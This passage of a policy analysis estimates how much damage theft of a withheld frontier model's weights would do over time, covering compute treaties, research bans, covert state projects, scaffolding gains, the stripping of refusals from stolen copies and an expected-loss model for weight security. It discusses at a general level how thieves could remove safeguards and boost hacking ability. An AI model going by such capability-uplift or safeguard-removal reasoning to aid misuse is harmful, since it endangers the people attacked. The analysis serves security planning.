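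### Stopping the growth of computing power

Many proposals for a coordinated pause limit the computing power anyone may use to train a model. Finke points out that AI development continues under such a limit, because better data and methods keep improving the models people can train within it.

A pause's effect on a withheld model also depends on who is below the limit. If a treaty sets the limit at what the leader has already used, the leader can't go further, but a rival seven months behind can continue at full speed until it draws level. *r* stays near 1 during that time, and the leader's old weights become ordinary within a year. If the treaty instead freezes every company at its present level, the leader stops in the same place, but the rival may not close the gap at all. *r* is then zero unless somebody cheats, and the old weights stay valuable indefinitely.

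A treaty could also stop the world's stock of AI chips from growing. The best available estimate of the effect comes from the AI Futures Model, a forecasting tool that one of its developers ran with the assumptions of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. If nothing intervenes, the model predicts an "Automated Coder", an AI that could take over an AI company's programming, in 2030. If computing power for experiments and training stops growing at the start of 2027, the date moves to 2039. Progress that would have taken three years then takes twelve, so the pace falls to about a quarter. If growth stops only at the start of 2029, the Automated Coder arrives in March 2031. The remaining progress then takes about 2.2 years instead of 1.2, so the pace falls by less than half.

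The developer then worked out by hand why the answer should be about four:

1. Ten times as much computing power for experiments makes research about 2.5 times as productive. A hundred times as many programmers makes it perhaps three times as productive.
2. Computing power for experiments is growing two- to threefold a year and staff by a factor of 1.5 to 2. The extra computing power therefore adds about 40% to research effort each year, and the extra staff about 15%.
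3. On a logarithmic scale, computing power supplies about 70% of the growth in research effort: ln 1.4 ÷ (ln 1.4 + ln 1.15) ≈ 0.7. Without it, effort grows at only 30% of its former rate.
4. Progress in methods doesn't fall to 30% of its former speed at once, since researchers keep the chips they already have. It slows gradually, and averages about half speed over the first twelve years.
5. Training runs stop growing too. If bigger runs used to supply about half of all progress, what remains is half of the other half, which is a quarter.

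This calculation leaves out AI taking over research. The developer thought this and the other simplifications would roughly cancel out. The figures in the first step rest partly on interviews and surveys, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) still lists how far better methods depend on computing power as an open research question.

If the estimate is right, *r* averages about 0.25 over twelve years, but it starts higher because the slowdown takes time to arrive. In the first months after the stop, training runs no longer grow but methods still improve at nearly full speed, so *r* is close to 0.5. Later it falls towards 0.15, which is half of 30%. A thief who is only seven months behind would do most of the catching up in the early, faster period, so the lead would last somewhat longer than fourteen months, well short of the 28 months that a constant 0.25 would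 give. A thief who starts three years behind would do much more of the catching up at the slower pace.

The run in which computing power stops growing in 2029 fits this reading. It implies an *r* of about 0.55 (1.2 ÷ 2.2) over its short period. A stop that late leaves rivals with more chips and a smaller gap to close, so a withheld model would lose its lead almost as fast as if only the leader had paused.

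### Restricting research as well

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would also stop work on better methods. It forbids research that advances general AI or would make cheating on the agreement harder to detect, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. It also bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 took. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Nobody may keep more than sixteen H100s (a standard AI chip in 2025) or their equivalent outside a monitored site.

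Scher and colleagues call the research ban regrettable but argue that the limits would fail without it. The computing power needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, so after a little over four years a run of 10²² operations would be as good as a run of 10²⁴ was at the start (3^4.2 ≈ 100), and nobody would be monitoring it. Eventually ordinary home computers would be enough. A single discovery can also cut the computing power needed sharply. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut it by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of progress in methods.

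Under this agreement, a rival can hardly catch up legally. Suppose a withheld model took 10²⁷ operations to train, a thousand times the limit. If training methods kept improving threefold a year, a rival training at the limit would need more than six years to match it. If the ban stopped nine-tenths of that improvement, the rival would need more than sixty years.

That also suggests where a figure like *r* = 0.05 could come from. If half of all progress came from bigger training runs, which the pause stops, and the research ban prevents nine-tenths of the other half, progress continues at a twentieth of its old pace. Nobody has tested whether a ban could be that effective. Scher and colleagues think a ban could work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research. Governments would interview these people, protect whistleblowers and check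 that permitted training runs use only approved methods. Scher and colleagues cite the existing restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research as precedents. But a ban on AI research would probably be harder to enforce than one on nuclear weapons, because inspectors can look for the uranium or plutonium a weapon needs, and a better training method can be written on a sheet of paper.

The decline would also be less smooth than a rate of 0.05 implies. If methods supply half of all progress, another discovery as large as the transformer would equal about eleven months of progress at the old pace. A rival that made one in secret, and had enough chips to use it, would close a seven-month gap in one step, and the developer of the withheld model would have no way of knowing that the rival had caught up.

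### Publishing the research instead

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Kokotajlo co-wrote. It recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They would jointly regulate AI development and let it continue slowly, with most of the improvement coming from more computing power. Chips are large and countable, so governments can keep them from cheats much more easily than they can keep ideas from them.

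The preferred version also makes nearly all AI research public. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, everyone could see the training code and designs that a company's researchers see, and run the same experiments. The weights would stay secret, even from the researchers. The post admits that companies would have to give up very valuable secrets, and the United States a large part of its lead over China.

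Openness therefore raises *r* for lawful laboratories, which can read how a competitor built its model and, if they have the chips, copy the method. Stealing the weights would save such a laboratory only a training run. Criminals who rely on downloads would gain nothing from the openness, because the plan also bans new advanced open-weight models, although according to the proposal the plan would still work without that ban.

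One of the plan's authors has estimated, for three levels of openness, how much of the progress would leak to covert projects, which are hidden efforts to build stronger models in breach of the deal. At the middle level, researchers work inside a secured area and auditors release edited reports. At the strictest level, researchers and auditors stay inside for long periods and almost no information comes out.

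| Openness | Methods and data leaked | Weights protected | Share of all progress leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research public | 67% | 90% | 38% |
| Edited reports | 47% | 99% | 24% |
| Almost nothing released | 14% | 99.9% | 7% |

The author's table mislabels the figures for methods and data as the fraction "defended". The totals in the last column follow only if these figures are the fraction leaked. The figures for weights are correctly labelled as the fraction protected. The author assumes that half of all progress comes from methods and data and half from training runs, so with all research public the total leaked is 0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 10% = 38.5%. For edited reports it is 0.5 × 47% + 0.5 × 1% = 24%, and for the strictest level 0.5 × 14% + 0.5 × 0.1% ≈ 7%. If the figures for methods and data were the fraction defended, the totals would be about 22%, 27% and 43%, and the most secretive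 arrangement would leak the most. The plan's discussion of openness also lists 67%, 47% and 14% as leaks.

With the columns in the correct order, ideas make up nearly everything that leaks. Stolen weights account for five of the 38 percentage points, half a point of the 24 and almost none of the seven.

These shares give a rough catch-up rate for a covert project that doesn't steal any weights. Suppose lawful development slows to a quarter of its old pace, and the covert project advances only through leaked ideas. Its *r* is about 0.08 if all research is public (0.25 × 33.5%), 0.06 with edited reports and 0.02 with almost nothing released. In those cases, a seven-month lead would last about 7, 10 or 33 years. The project's own discoveries would shorten these periods, and a shortage of chips for testing ideas would lengthen them. The author calls the underlying percentages rough guesses, so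 the order of the three cases is more reliable than the numbers.

Some critics think openness is the plan's main fault. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one argued that researchers free to publish would probably find a method efficient enough to make superhuman AI on modest hardware. This critic wanted governments to restrict AI knowledge to people with security clearances. The authors replied that this would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. Another commenter asked what would happen once both governments knew of such a method, since either could then use it secretly.

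This dispute also affects the value of old weights. If progress depends mostly on large numbers of chips, as the plan assumes, publishing ideas helps a cheat only a little, and the withheld weights remain well worth stealing. If the critic is right, a cheat could soon build something better from published papers. The old weights would then lose their value, but the cheat's ability to build a better model would be a bigger worry than their theft.

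### What a cheat gains from finished weights

A covert project may have skilled staff and good ideas, but it will be short of chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Its median estimate is that a competent Chinese covert project could divert roughly 0.5% of the world's computing power, and it says an American one could probably divert about the same. In the scenario, the world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029, so a covert project would have the equivalent of about a million.

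Suppose a withheld model took three months to train on ten million chips. A lawful rival with as many chips could repeat the run in three months. A covert project with a million of the same chips would need thirty months, during which inspectors, informants or measurements of its electricity use might expose it. Stealing the finished weights therefore saves the covert project ten times as much training time as it saves the rival, and spares it most of the risk of discovery.

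Theft would also shorten the "breakout time" on which some treaties would rely. The proposed treaty modelled on the Iran nuclear deal aims for at least two to three years between the time a country starts cheating and the time it reaches gravely dangerous AI. Suppose a treaty achieves three years for a country that starts from its own best model and advances at *r* = 0.25. In those three years, the country would make as much progress as it would have made in nine months at the old pace. If it stole a model seven months ahead, it would have only two months' progress left to make, which would take eight months at the slower pace. Other governments would have eight months to notice and respond instead of 36. The same proposal suggests destroying the weights of some of the strongest existing models, including GPT-6, so that a cheating country would have to start from further back.

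A cheat that steals the weights may still lack the computing power to exploit them. This objection is serious if the model is mainly used for research, because how much it speeds up research depends on the number of chips. A model that makes research five times as fast on twenty million chips might make it only 1.2 times as fast on the one million chips of a covert project. The project would have a better model than its own government's lawful laboratories but would still fall steadily behind anyone using a similar model on many more chips.

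The objection also applies to small thieves. The MIRI draft lets people keep up to sixteen H100s without monitoring. Each has 80 gigabytes of memory, so sixteen hold about 1.3 terabytes. A model of several terabytes wouldn't fit unless an engineer compressed it, and the thieves couldn't easily rent more chips, because the owners of large data centres would have to account for how their chips were used. A strict chip treaty could therefore reduce the damage criminals can do with stolen weights, even as it makes the head start last longer.

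A state's covert project doesn't have this difficulty. A three-terabyte model needs about forty H100s, so a million H100s could run some 25,000 copies, each answering many questions at once. That is more than enough for breaking into foreign networks or designing a weapon. The chip shortage makes it hard for a covert project to train a model long before it makes it hard to run a finished one, so the project would most like to steal the weights.

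### When a deal collapses

A covert project needs the weights while the deal lasts, but other thieves might steal them to use after it ends. One of Plan A's authors estimates a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously degrade within ten years. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* gives the figure as roughly 48% and adds that individual Plan A authors see only a 3 to 15% chance of the plan happening. If the risk were the same every year, a 50% chance over ten years would mean a little under 7% a year, or about 19% over a three-year hold.

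That may be optimistic. Under Plan A, new American data centres would go to Mongolia and Chinese ones to Canada, so that each side could easily destroy the other's if the deal failed. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that it has no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. In the scenario, the two presidents argue over a new training method until one gives way. The critique adds that a nuclear launch shows up on radar, whereas experts would disagree about whether a dangerous AI project was under way, and a government might trigger the destruction for unrelated reasons. The reply to the critique was that settling disputes ad hoc would still be better than no agreement, and that a better procedure would be welcome. Carlsmith has broader doubts about pauses lasting several decades, because a change of leadership can take a country out of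 an agreement and research into methods is hard to police.

Once a deal collapses, everyone resumes from the best model they have. Suppose *L* is 7 months and *r* is 0.05, and a rival steals the withheld weights in the second year and hides them until the deal fails at the end of the sixth. By then the rival's own model has gained only 3.6 months of progress, so starting from the stolen model puts it 3.4 months ahead of where it would otherwise be. In a unilateral pause, weights stolen that long ago would have become worthless years earlier.

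How much those 3.4 months matter depends on the race that follows. If countries kept building data centres during the pause, as Plan A recommends, they would have far more chips, and a laboratory without the stolen model might close the gap in weeks. But if AI is by then doing much of the research, a small early lead can grow quickly. And if the two sides carried out their threats and destroyed the new data centres, both would be left with small agreed reserves of chips. Training another leading model would then take them a long time, so a finished one would be worth more than it had been before the deal.

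A government that plans to leave the agreement has a similar reason to steal first. Finke recommends letting countries withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, because the fastest large AI data centre so far took about four months to build. The notice is meant to let the others keep their lead over a newcomer that has just acquired chips. A newcomer that already had the leader's weights would catch up as soon as its chips were running. If the agreement had a fixed end date, which Finke also discusses, the thief would even know in advance how long it had.

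Barnett and Scher warn that stolen weights would complicate coordination between countries. A theft could also help end a deal, because a government that discovers its partner has copied its best model has lost the lead that made waiting feel safe and has good reason to doubt the partner's other promises.

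## Why an old model can stay dangerous or become more useful to a thief

A model's weights don't change while it is withheld, but people may learn to do more with them. The argument that theft matters less with time holds only if this doesn't happen, or if rivals' progress outweighs it. Better software and cheaper chips can make old weights more dangerous than they were on the first day, while fixing the systems an attacker would target makes them less dangerous.

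### Getting more out of the same weights

Developers can improve a finished model without retraining it from scratch. They can connect it to a web browser, show it worked examples, have it produce many answers and pick the best, or train it briefly on new data. They can also build a scaffold, a program that runs the model in a loop, gives it tools and keeps track of its work.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measured such techniques by their "compute-equivalent gain". A gain of 5 means that the technique improves a model's score as much as training it with five times the computing power would. Most of the techniques they reviewed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. The extra training typically took less than 1% of the computing power used for the original training. In one example, a model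 made 100 attempts at each maths problem, and a second model rated them and submitted the best. This let a model with 6 billion weights beat one with 175 billion, which had taken about 26 times as much computing power to train. But each answer took about 200 times as much computing power to produce.

By RAND's growth rates for computing power and methods together, leading models advance about fifteenfold a year. At that rate, a fivefold gain equals about seven months of progress (12 × ln 5 ÷ ln 15), and a twentyfold gain about thirteen. If somebody invented a technique with gains in that range while a model was being withheld, and it improved the ability that led the developer to withhold it, the old weights would become as dangerous as a model seven to thirteen months newer.

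That is probably too pessimistic as a general rule. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their scores from other papers, which may have picked tests that favored the technique. Most techniques helped only with certain tasks, and nobody knew how much combining several would help. Developers have also adopted many of the techniques of 2023, so a model withheld in 2026 already benefits from them, and only later inventions can make it more dangerous.

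Researchers keep producing techniques that improve a model after its initial training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that improvements increasingly come from developers applying such techniques. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had stronger models write scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, without changing its weights. The best scaffold raised its average score from 0.49 to 0.91 on four tests of reasoning about what other people know and want. Much of the gain came from using ordinary program code for steps that the weak model often got wrong. On one test, the scaffolds reduced the questions to a set of rules, so the result may not carry over to less regular tasks.

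Hacking is a more worrying case because a program can check whether an attack has worked. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) improved an existing model's results on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40% with a small computing budget.

It is unclear how much better scaffolds can still get. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared 18 models on a range of tests and found that changing the scaffold could, at best, give the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost, which they equated to roughly two years of normal progress. But some scaffolds made some models worse, and every comparison depends on the one general-purpose scaffold they used as a baseline. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR found that two commercial scaffolds did no better than its own, simpler ones at helping Opus 4.5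 and GPT-5 complete long tasks. A thief would therefore probably gain more from a scaffold built for one narrow purpose than from a better general one.

A thief with enough chips and skill could also train the stolen model further. *Thomson* (2026) describes extra training that raised the average score of Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model, from 65.1 to 71.9. Using four times as much computing power on each answer raised the original model's score only to 71.2.

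Further training works best on skills the model already has. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) finds that a skill missing from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, is hard to add later unless the later training lasts about as long as pretraining did. In the experiments of *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning selected and refined ways of reasoning that the model had learned in pretraining, but it produced no new ones. A thief can therefore strengthen an ability that an old model partly has, but adding one it lacks would probably take another large training run.

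New techniques also improve whatever model the thief could have used without stealing, so they can increase the harm the thief can do without lengthening the head start. The evidence on which model benefits more is mixed. In experiments by Qian and colleagues, scaffolds helped the weaker of two models more, which would narrow the stolen model's lead. But AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that extra computing power helped newer models more than older ones, which would widen it.

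A developer might not notice that a withheld model had become more dangerous. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) points out that companies mostly reassess a model after a training event, such as the end of a run, although a new scaffold can extend what the model does without any training. A developer that has paused training would lack that trigger, so it would have to retest the withheld model on a schedule, using the newest tools.

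### Cheaper computing

In August 2025, Epoch AI reported in *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* that one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI calculated that, at about half a byte per weight, Nvidia's RTX 4090 could hold a model of up to 28 billion weights and the newer RTX 5090 one of up to 40 billion. It then fitted one trend to the best open models that fit and another to the best models of any size. The average gap between the trends was 6.3 to 7.4 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning and one combined index, and 12.4 months on a ranking by users' votes. Developers often tune small models to popular tests, so the gap in everyday use may be longer.

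The finding is about newer, smaller models that match an old one's scores, so it mostly supports the argument that theft matters less with time. The old model stays the same size. According to Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion weights, which wouldn't fit on thirty of these cards even at half a byte each.

Old weights get cheaper to run, but more slowly than headline prices fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given test score falls five- to tenfold a year. Better methods, including newer models that do the same work with less computing, account for about a factor of three. Cheaper hardware and competition account for the rest, a factor of roughly 1.7 to 3.3 a year, and a thief running old weights can count on only that part.

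Cheaper computing also lets a thief on a fixed budget get more out of the model. AISI estimated the length of hacking tasks that leading models could complete 80% of the time, measured by the time a skilled person would need. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the estimate rose from about 2 hours to 14. If the cost of running old weights halves every year, the same money buys twenty times as many tokens after about 4.3 years (2^4.3 ≈ 20). A thief who could afford only two-hour tasks at the start of a hold might then afford tasks that would take a skilled person nearly two working days.

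This matters most to thieves with many targets. At the prices AISI paid to run Opus, 50 million tokens cost around $40, so a gang attacking one rich company could afford them from the first day. Attacking ten thousand small companies would cost about $400,000, and a fall in price could make that worthwhile. The benefit also depends on the task. Extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work. On a test of medical advice, AISI's models stopped improving within the usual budget.

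### Copies without safeguards

A developer can't filter requests to a stolen copy or close the thief's account, and whoever runs the copy can remove its refusals. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the nonprofit SaferAI in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that the testers couldn't finish the hacking benchmark. The open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks. Opus 4.7's refusals wouldn't offer lasting protection if someone stole its weights.

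A developer might spend three years building safeguards and then sell access to a withheld model safely, but a thief who stole the weights would still get a copy without them. Waiting therefore doesn't reduce this loss of safeguards, and selling access doesn't make theft harmless the way publishing the weights would.

Old weights may also help a thief understand the developer's later models. Companies often reuse architecture, data and training methods, so a thief could study the old model in private and find weaknesses that its successor shares. A long pause might make the old weights more useful for this, because the next model could directly continue the withheld one instead of coming three generations later. They would be less useful if the developer had used the pause to change its methods.

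### Repairing software before attackers reach it

The danger of a hacking model also depends on the software it could attack. If defenders find and repair that software's flaws first, a thief gets less from the same weights. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing so that defenders could use Mythos Preview to do this.

The May 2026 update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 software flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had also used Mythos Preview to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and many other programs reuse, and the model flagged 6,202 apparently serious flaws. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real, of which 1,094 were serious. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the software's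 maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called it "weird" that so few flaws had been fixed and objected to Anthropic withholding the details. Anthropic had explained that maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, that its count probably missed some fixes, and that maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked it to send reports more slowly. Openwall (2026) copied Anthropic's public count of flaws of every severity in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated the count in November. Comparing the two versions is a way to check whether so few flaws had been fixed only because little time had passed.

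| Open-source flaws of all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a fix | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a fix | 6% | 12% |
| Reported without a known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of reported flaws without a fix tripled, even though the share with a fix doubled. Some of the November reports may be false alarms, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without an independent check, and maintainers may decide that some real flaws aren't worth fixing. Even so, finding flaws is much faster than fixing them. The new count also addresses part of Schneier's complaint, because it lists many of the affected programs and outsiders can use it to check details that Anthropic publishes later.

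Companies that repair their own code do better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Customers using another Claude model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic says this was largely because they didn't have to wait for volunteers.

A fix protects people only once they install it. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices, that would let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. The library's maintainers have fixed it, but each manufacturer then has to put the new version into its own update, and each owner has to install that. Until then, the fix can help an attacker by showing where the flaw is, as the tests of GLM-5.3 on Firefox patches demonstrated. According to The Next Web, SaferAI's Henry Papadatos says a hospital can't change tactics in a week the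 way a ransomware gang can. Some old machines will never get an update, and a stolen model will remain useful against them as long as they stay connected.

In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, described two possible futures. In the better one, software contains a huge but finite number of flaws that AI can find, and defenders work through them. In the worse one, each new model finds kinds of flaw that nobody had imagined. The worse future is more worrying for new models than for an old one. If defenders search the same code with the withheld model, and later with stronger ones, they should eventually find most of what a thief could find with the old weights. New code will contain new flaws, but developers can look for them before release.

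That only works if defenders can use the model or something as good. Hiding a model from everyone prevents misuse through the developer's own service, but also prevents the repairs that would make a later theft less harmful. Anthropic has widened access over time. When it launched Glasswing, it warned that defensive work might take years, and in October 2026 it introduced three levels of access for security professionals who qualify.

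### Biological misuse

Hacking is the best case for defenders, and biological weapons are a harder one. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. If a developer withholds a model for this reason, defenders can't simply use it to list the dangers and fix each one, because the list would itself be dangerous and most of the dangers would have no quick fix.

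A software company can sometimes repair a flaw in days. The first widely tested Covid-19 vaccines came into use about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That was exceptionally fast, and much of the world waited longer. Broader defences, such as earlier detection of outbreaks, stocks of protective equipment and cleaner indoor air, require money, factories and building work. They could reduce the harm from a stolen model over a long hold, but only if governments pay for them, and most of the danger might remain after two years. By then, a hacking model could be nearly obsolete against well-maintained networks.

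### When an equally capable open model exists

Residual harm is the damage a theft can still do after the head start has gone. An equally capable open-weight model seems to reduce it to almost nothing. Downloading that model is free and usually legal, and nobody investigates it as a theft. It comes with tools that other users have built, and new scaffolds and training methods work on it too, so they give the stolen model no advantage. If the open model refuses as little as GLM-5.2 did, the stolen model's missing safeguards make no difference either. The world may still be no safer, because everyone can now do what the thief could do.

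Two models can score the same on a general index but differ greatly in the ability that matters. Moonshot weakened K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits before it published the weights. Another developer might leave dangerous biology out of its training data, and research on further training suggests that outsiders would struggle to add it back cheaply. The withheld model may also have learned from data that nobody else has, such as a company's unpublished experiments. Its developer may also have tuned the model and its scaffold to work together. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that stealing only one of the two would be less serious, so a thief who took both could keep an advantage over people using an open model.

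Both positions can be right about different models. If tests show that an open model matches the ability that led a developer to withhold its model, stealing the withheld one adds little. Open models may already be close to this point in hacking. In April 2026 Stamos estimated that they would catch up at finding flaws in about six months, and GLM-5.3 came out that September, although it may not fully match Mythos Preview. In biology, if every careful developer removes the same dangerous knowledge from its open models, the withheld model could remain the easiest source of that knowledge for years.

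### Three paths for the damage

The damage from theft falls to zero, or nearly zero, if somebody publishes a model that matches the withheld one in every dangerous ability and the old weights contain no special data. It can also fall that far if defenders fix every serious weakness the model could exploit, but this is much less likely because some machines never get updates. For an ordinary commercial model that its developer has stopped selling, the damage will probably fall this far, as it would have for GPT-4.

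If rivals catch up in general but not in every ability, the damage from a theft shrinks but doesn't disappear. A state loses the benefit of the head start within months or years, but a criminal group or a terrorist can still use an ability that no open model offers. How much damage remains depends on the thief's aims and on how slowly defences improve. The remaining damage would probably be small for a hacking model that defenders had used for several years, and large for a model that could help design a pathogen.

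The damage from a theft can also rise before it falls. This requires better tools or more computing to bring out a dangerous ability in the withheld model before open competitors and defences arrive. That is unlikely in an ordinary commercial race, because the same progress soon produces better open models, but a coordinated pause can make it much more likely. Under Plan A, for example, chips would keep accumulating and researchers would publish their methods, while governments banned new advanced open-weight models. Each year, criminals could run old weights more cheaply and with better scaffolds, and they would have nothing equivalent to download. The MIRI draft's limits on chips and research would slow this rise.

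## How much security a long hold needs

A developer that plans to withhold a model for five years has to decide how much risk of theft it can accept, and whether it can accept more later. The last premise of the argument that theft matters less with time is that the developer can accept more risk later, because a late theft does less damage. Whether that is true depends on how fast the damage falls and how much of it is permanent.

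### Expected loss over five years

Call the damage from a theft on the first day 100. Part of it, *F*, is residual harm, which stays constant. The rest shrinks in step with the head start. A theft *t* years into the hold then does damage

*D*(*t*) = *F* + (100 − *F*) · max(0, 1 − *r*·*t*/*L*)

Let *h* be the yearly risk that somebody steals the weights, given that nobody has done so yet. If *h* never changes, the chance that the weights are still safe after *t* years is e^(−*ht*). At *h* = 10%, the chance of a theft at some point in five years is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%. (Because *h* is a continuous rate, 10% means a 9.5% chance in the first full year.)

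The expected loss multiplies the chance of a theft at each moment by the damage it would do then, and adds up the results over a hold of *T* years:

Expected loss = ∫₀ᵀ *h* · e^(−*ht*) · *D*(*t*) d*t*

When *F* is zero and the head start runs out before the hold ends, the expected loss is 100 · (1 − (1 − e^(−*x*))/*x*), where *x* = *hL*/*r*. With a head start of seven months (0.583 years), *h* = 10% and *r* = 0.25, *x* is 0.233 and the expected loss is 10.8.

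The table gives the results for a five-year hold with *L* = 7 months. The last column shows the tolerable yearly risk, the highest *h* that keeps the expected loss at or below 5. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Catch-up rate (*r*) | Residual harm (*F*) | Expected loss at *h* = 10% | Tolerable yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 39 | 1.0% |
| 0.05 | 0 | 32 | 1.3% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 11 | 4.4% |
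| 1 | 0 | 3 | 17.7% |
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 4.4% |

A developer whose rivals have stopped needs to make its weights about seventeen times as hard to steal as it would if they kept going. The limit of 5 is a choice, and a government worried about a pandemic might set it at 1. With *r* at zero, the tolerable risk would then be 0.2% a year.

Modest residual harm changes the result as much as a large fall in *r*. With *r* = 1 and *F* = 20, more than three-quarters of the expected loss comes from residual harm, because the head start lasts only seven months while the residual harm lasts all five years. Extending the hold to ten years raises the expected loss from 10 to 15. Without residual harm, it would stay at 3 however long the hold lasted.

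In the same case, suppose the developer keeps the theft risk at 2% a year for the first seven months, until rivals have caught up. It could then let the risk rise to about 5.6% a year and still keep the expected loss at 5. At 10%, the expected loss would be 7.8, compared with 2.4 if the risk stayed at 2% throughout. So the premise is right that security can be weaker later, but staying within a loss of 5 means the risk can less than triple, even though the damage from a theft has fallen by four-fifths.

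### "State-proof" security

Under one proposed standard, security is "state-proof" if even a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights would have an 80 to 90% chance of failing over two years. This standard roughly corresponds to RAND's highest security level, SL5. RAND describes the attackers at that level as equivalent to about a thousand experts working for years on one operation, backed by up to $1 billion and a state's resources.

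A 10% chance of theft over two years is a yearly risk of about 5%, and a 20% chance is a yearly risk of about 11%. At those rates, the chance of theft over five years is 23% to 43%, which is high for security described as state-proof.

The standard is good enough when *r* is 1 and there is no residual harm, since the tolerable risk is then 17.7%. It falls just short when *r* is 0.25, or when *r* is 1 and the residual harm is 20. In both cases the expected loss is about 6 even if 90% of efforts fail, and 92% would have to fail to bring it down to 5. When rivals have stopped completely, the expected loss is 23 at best, and 98% of efforts would have to fail. Going from 90% to 98% means cutting the attacker's chance of success by a factor of five, from 10% to 2%.

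These figures also assume a single attacker. If two states tried equally hard and independently, the yearly risk would double.

One critic who had worked in high-security computing doubted that any measures could protect a file in daily use for two years against such an effort. The critic also expected companies to reject the strictest measures, adopt something much weaker and call it equivalent. These doubts are serious because nobody has measured *h* for an AI developer, and a company can't learn much about a two-year operation from a two-week test of its defences. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that defence and intelligence agencies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. That would at least show what the measures cost and how much they interfere with research.

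### How attackers' incentives change

The yearly risk of theft is probably not constant, although assuming so simplifies the calculation. Intelligence services have other targets, and they may move their best people to newer ones as a withheld model loses its lead. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 10% and falls in proportion to the remaining head start. With *r* = 0.25 and no residual harm, the expected loss is about 7, compared with 11 under constant risk. Criminals who want the model for the residual harm it can do have no reason to lose interest at the same rate.

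In a coordinated pause, the withheld model remains one of the best in the world year after year, so attackers have good reason to persist. They also have time for slow operations. A state might need a year to recruit an employee and another for that employee to get near the weights. If no operation could succeed in its first year, a developer whose rivals kept advancing at *r* = 1 would lose nothing as long as there was no residual harm, because its head start would be gone before anyone could steal the model. With *r* = 0, the same delay would only reduce the expected loss from 39 to 33. An attacker might also already have somebody inside when the hold begins.

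Attackers' tools improve too. If their yearly chance of success doubled every year while *r* was 0.25, the expected damage per month would rise for nearly eleven months and then fall. It would rise at first because the attackers would be improving faster than the withheld model was losing value. With *r* = 1 it would fall from the start, and with *r* = 0 it would keep rising. Defenders' tools also improve, and OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. A developer that pauses alone would have to defend itself with an ageing model or buy a newer one from a competitor.

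A developer can take only limited comfort from several years without a theft. Suppose it thinks its security is equally likely to be strong, with a 2% yearly risk of theft, or weak, with a 20% yearly risk. Its initial estimate of the yearly risk is then 11%. After two years without a theft, the chance that its security is weak falls to 41%, and the estimate falls only to 9.4%. Even this small drop assumes the developer would notice a theft, and a spy agency could copy the weights and keep quiet.

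### A date or a test

The simplest rule for relaxing security is to pick a date. Finance departments can plan around a date, and everyone can tell when it has arrived. The alternative is to relax security only when tests show that the thieves of most concern already have a model as good as the withheld one.

Suppose a developer's expensive security keeps the risk of theft at 2% a year, and cheaper security would raise it to 10%. The developer expects rivals to catch up after seven months. The table's middle column gives its expected loss over five years if it switches to the cheaper security at seven months, whether or not rivals have caught up. The last column gives the loss if it waits until a theft would do no further damage.

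| What actually happens | Relaxing after seven months | Relaxing when the damage is zero |
|---|---|---|
| *r* = 1, no residual harm | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| *r* = 0.25, no residual harm | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| *r* = 0, no residual harm | 36 | 9.5 |
| *r* = 1, residual harm of 20 | 7.8 | 2.4 |

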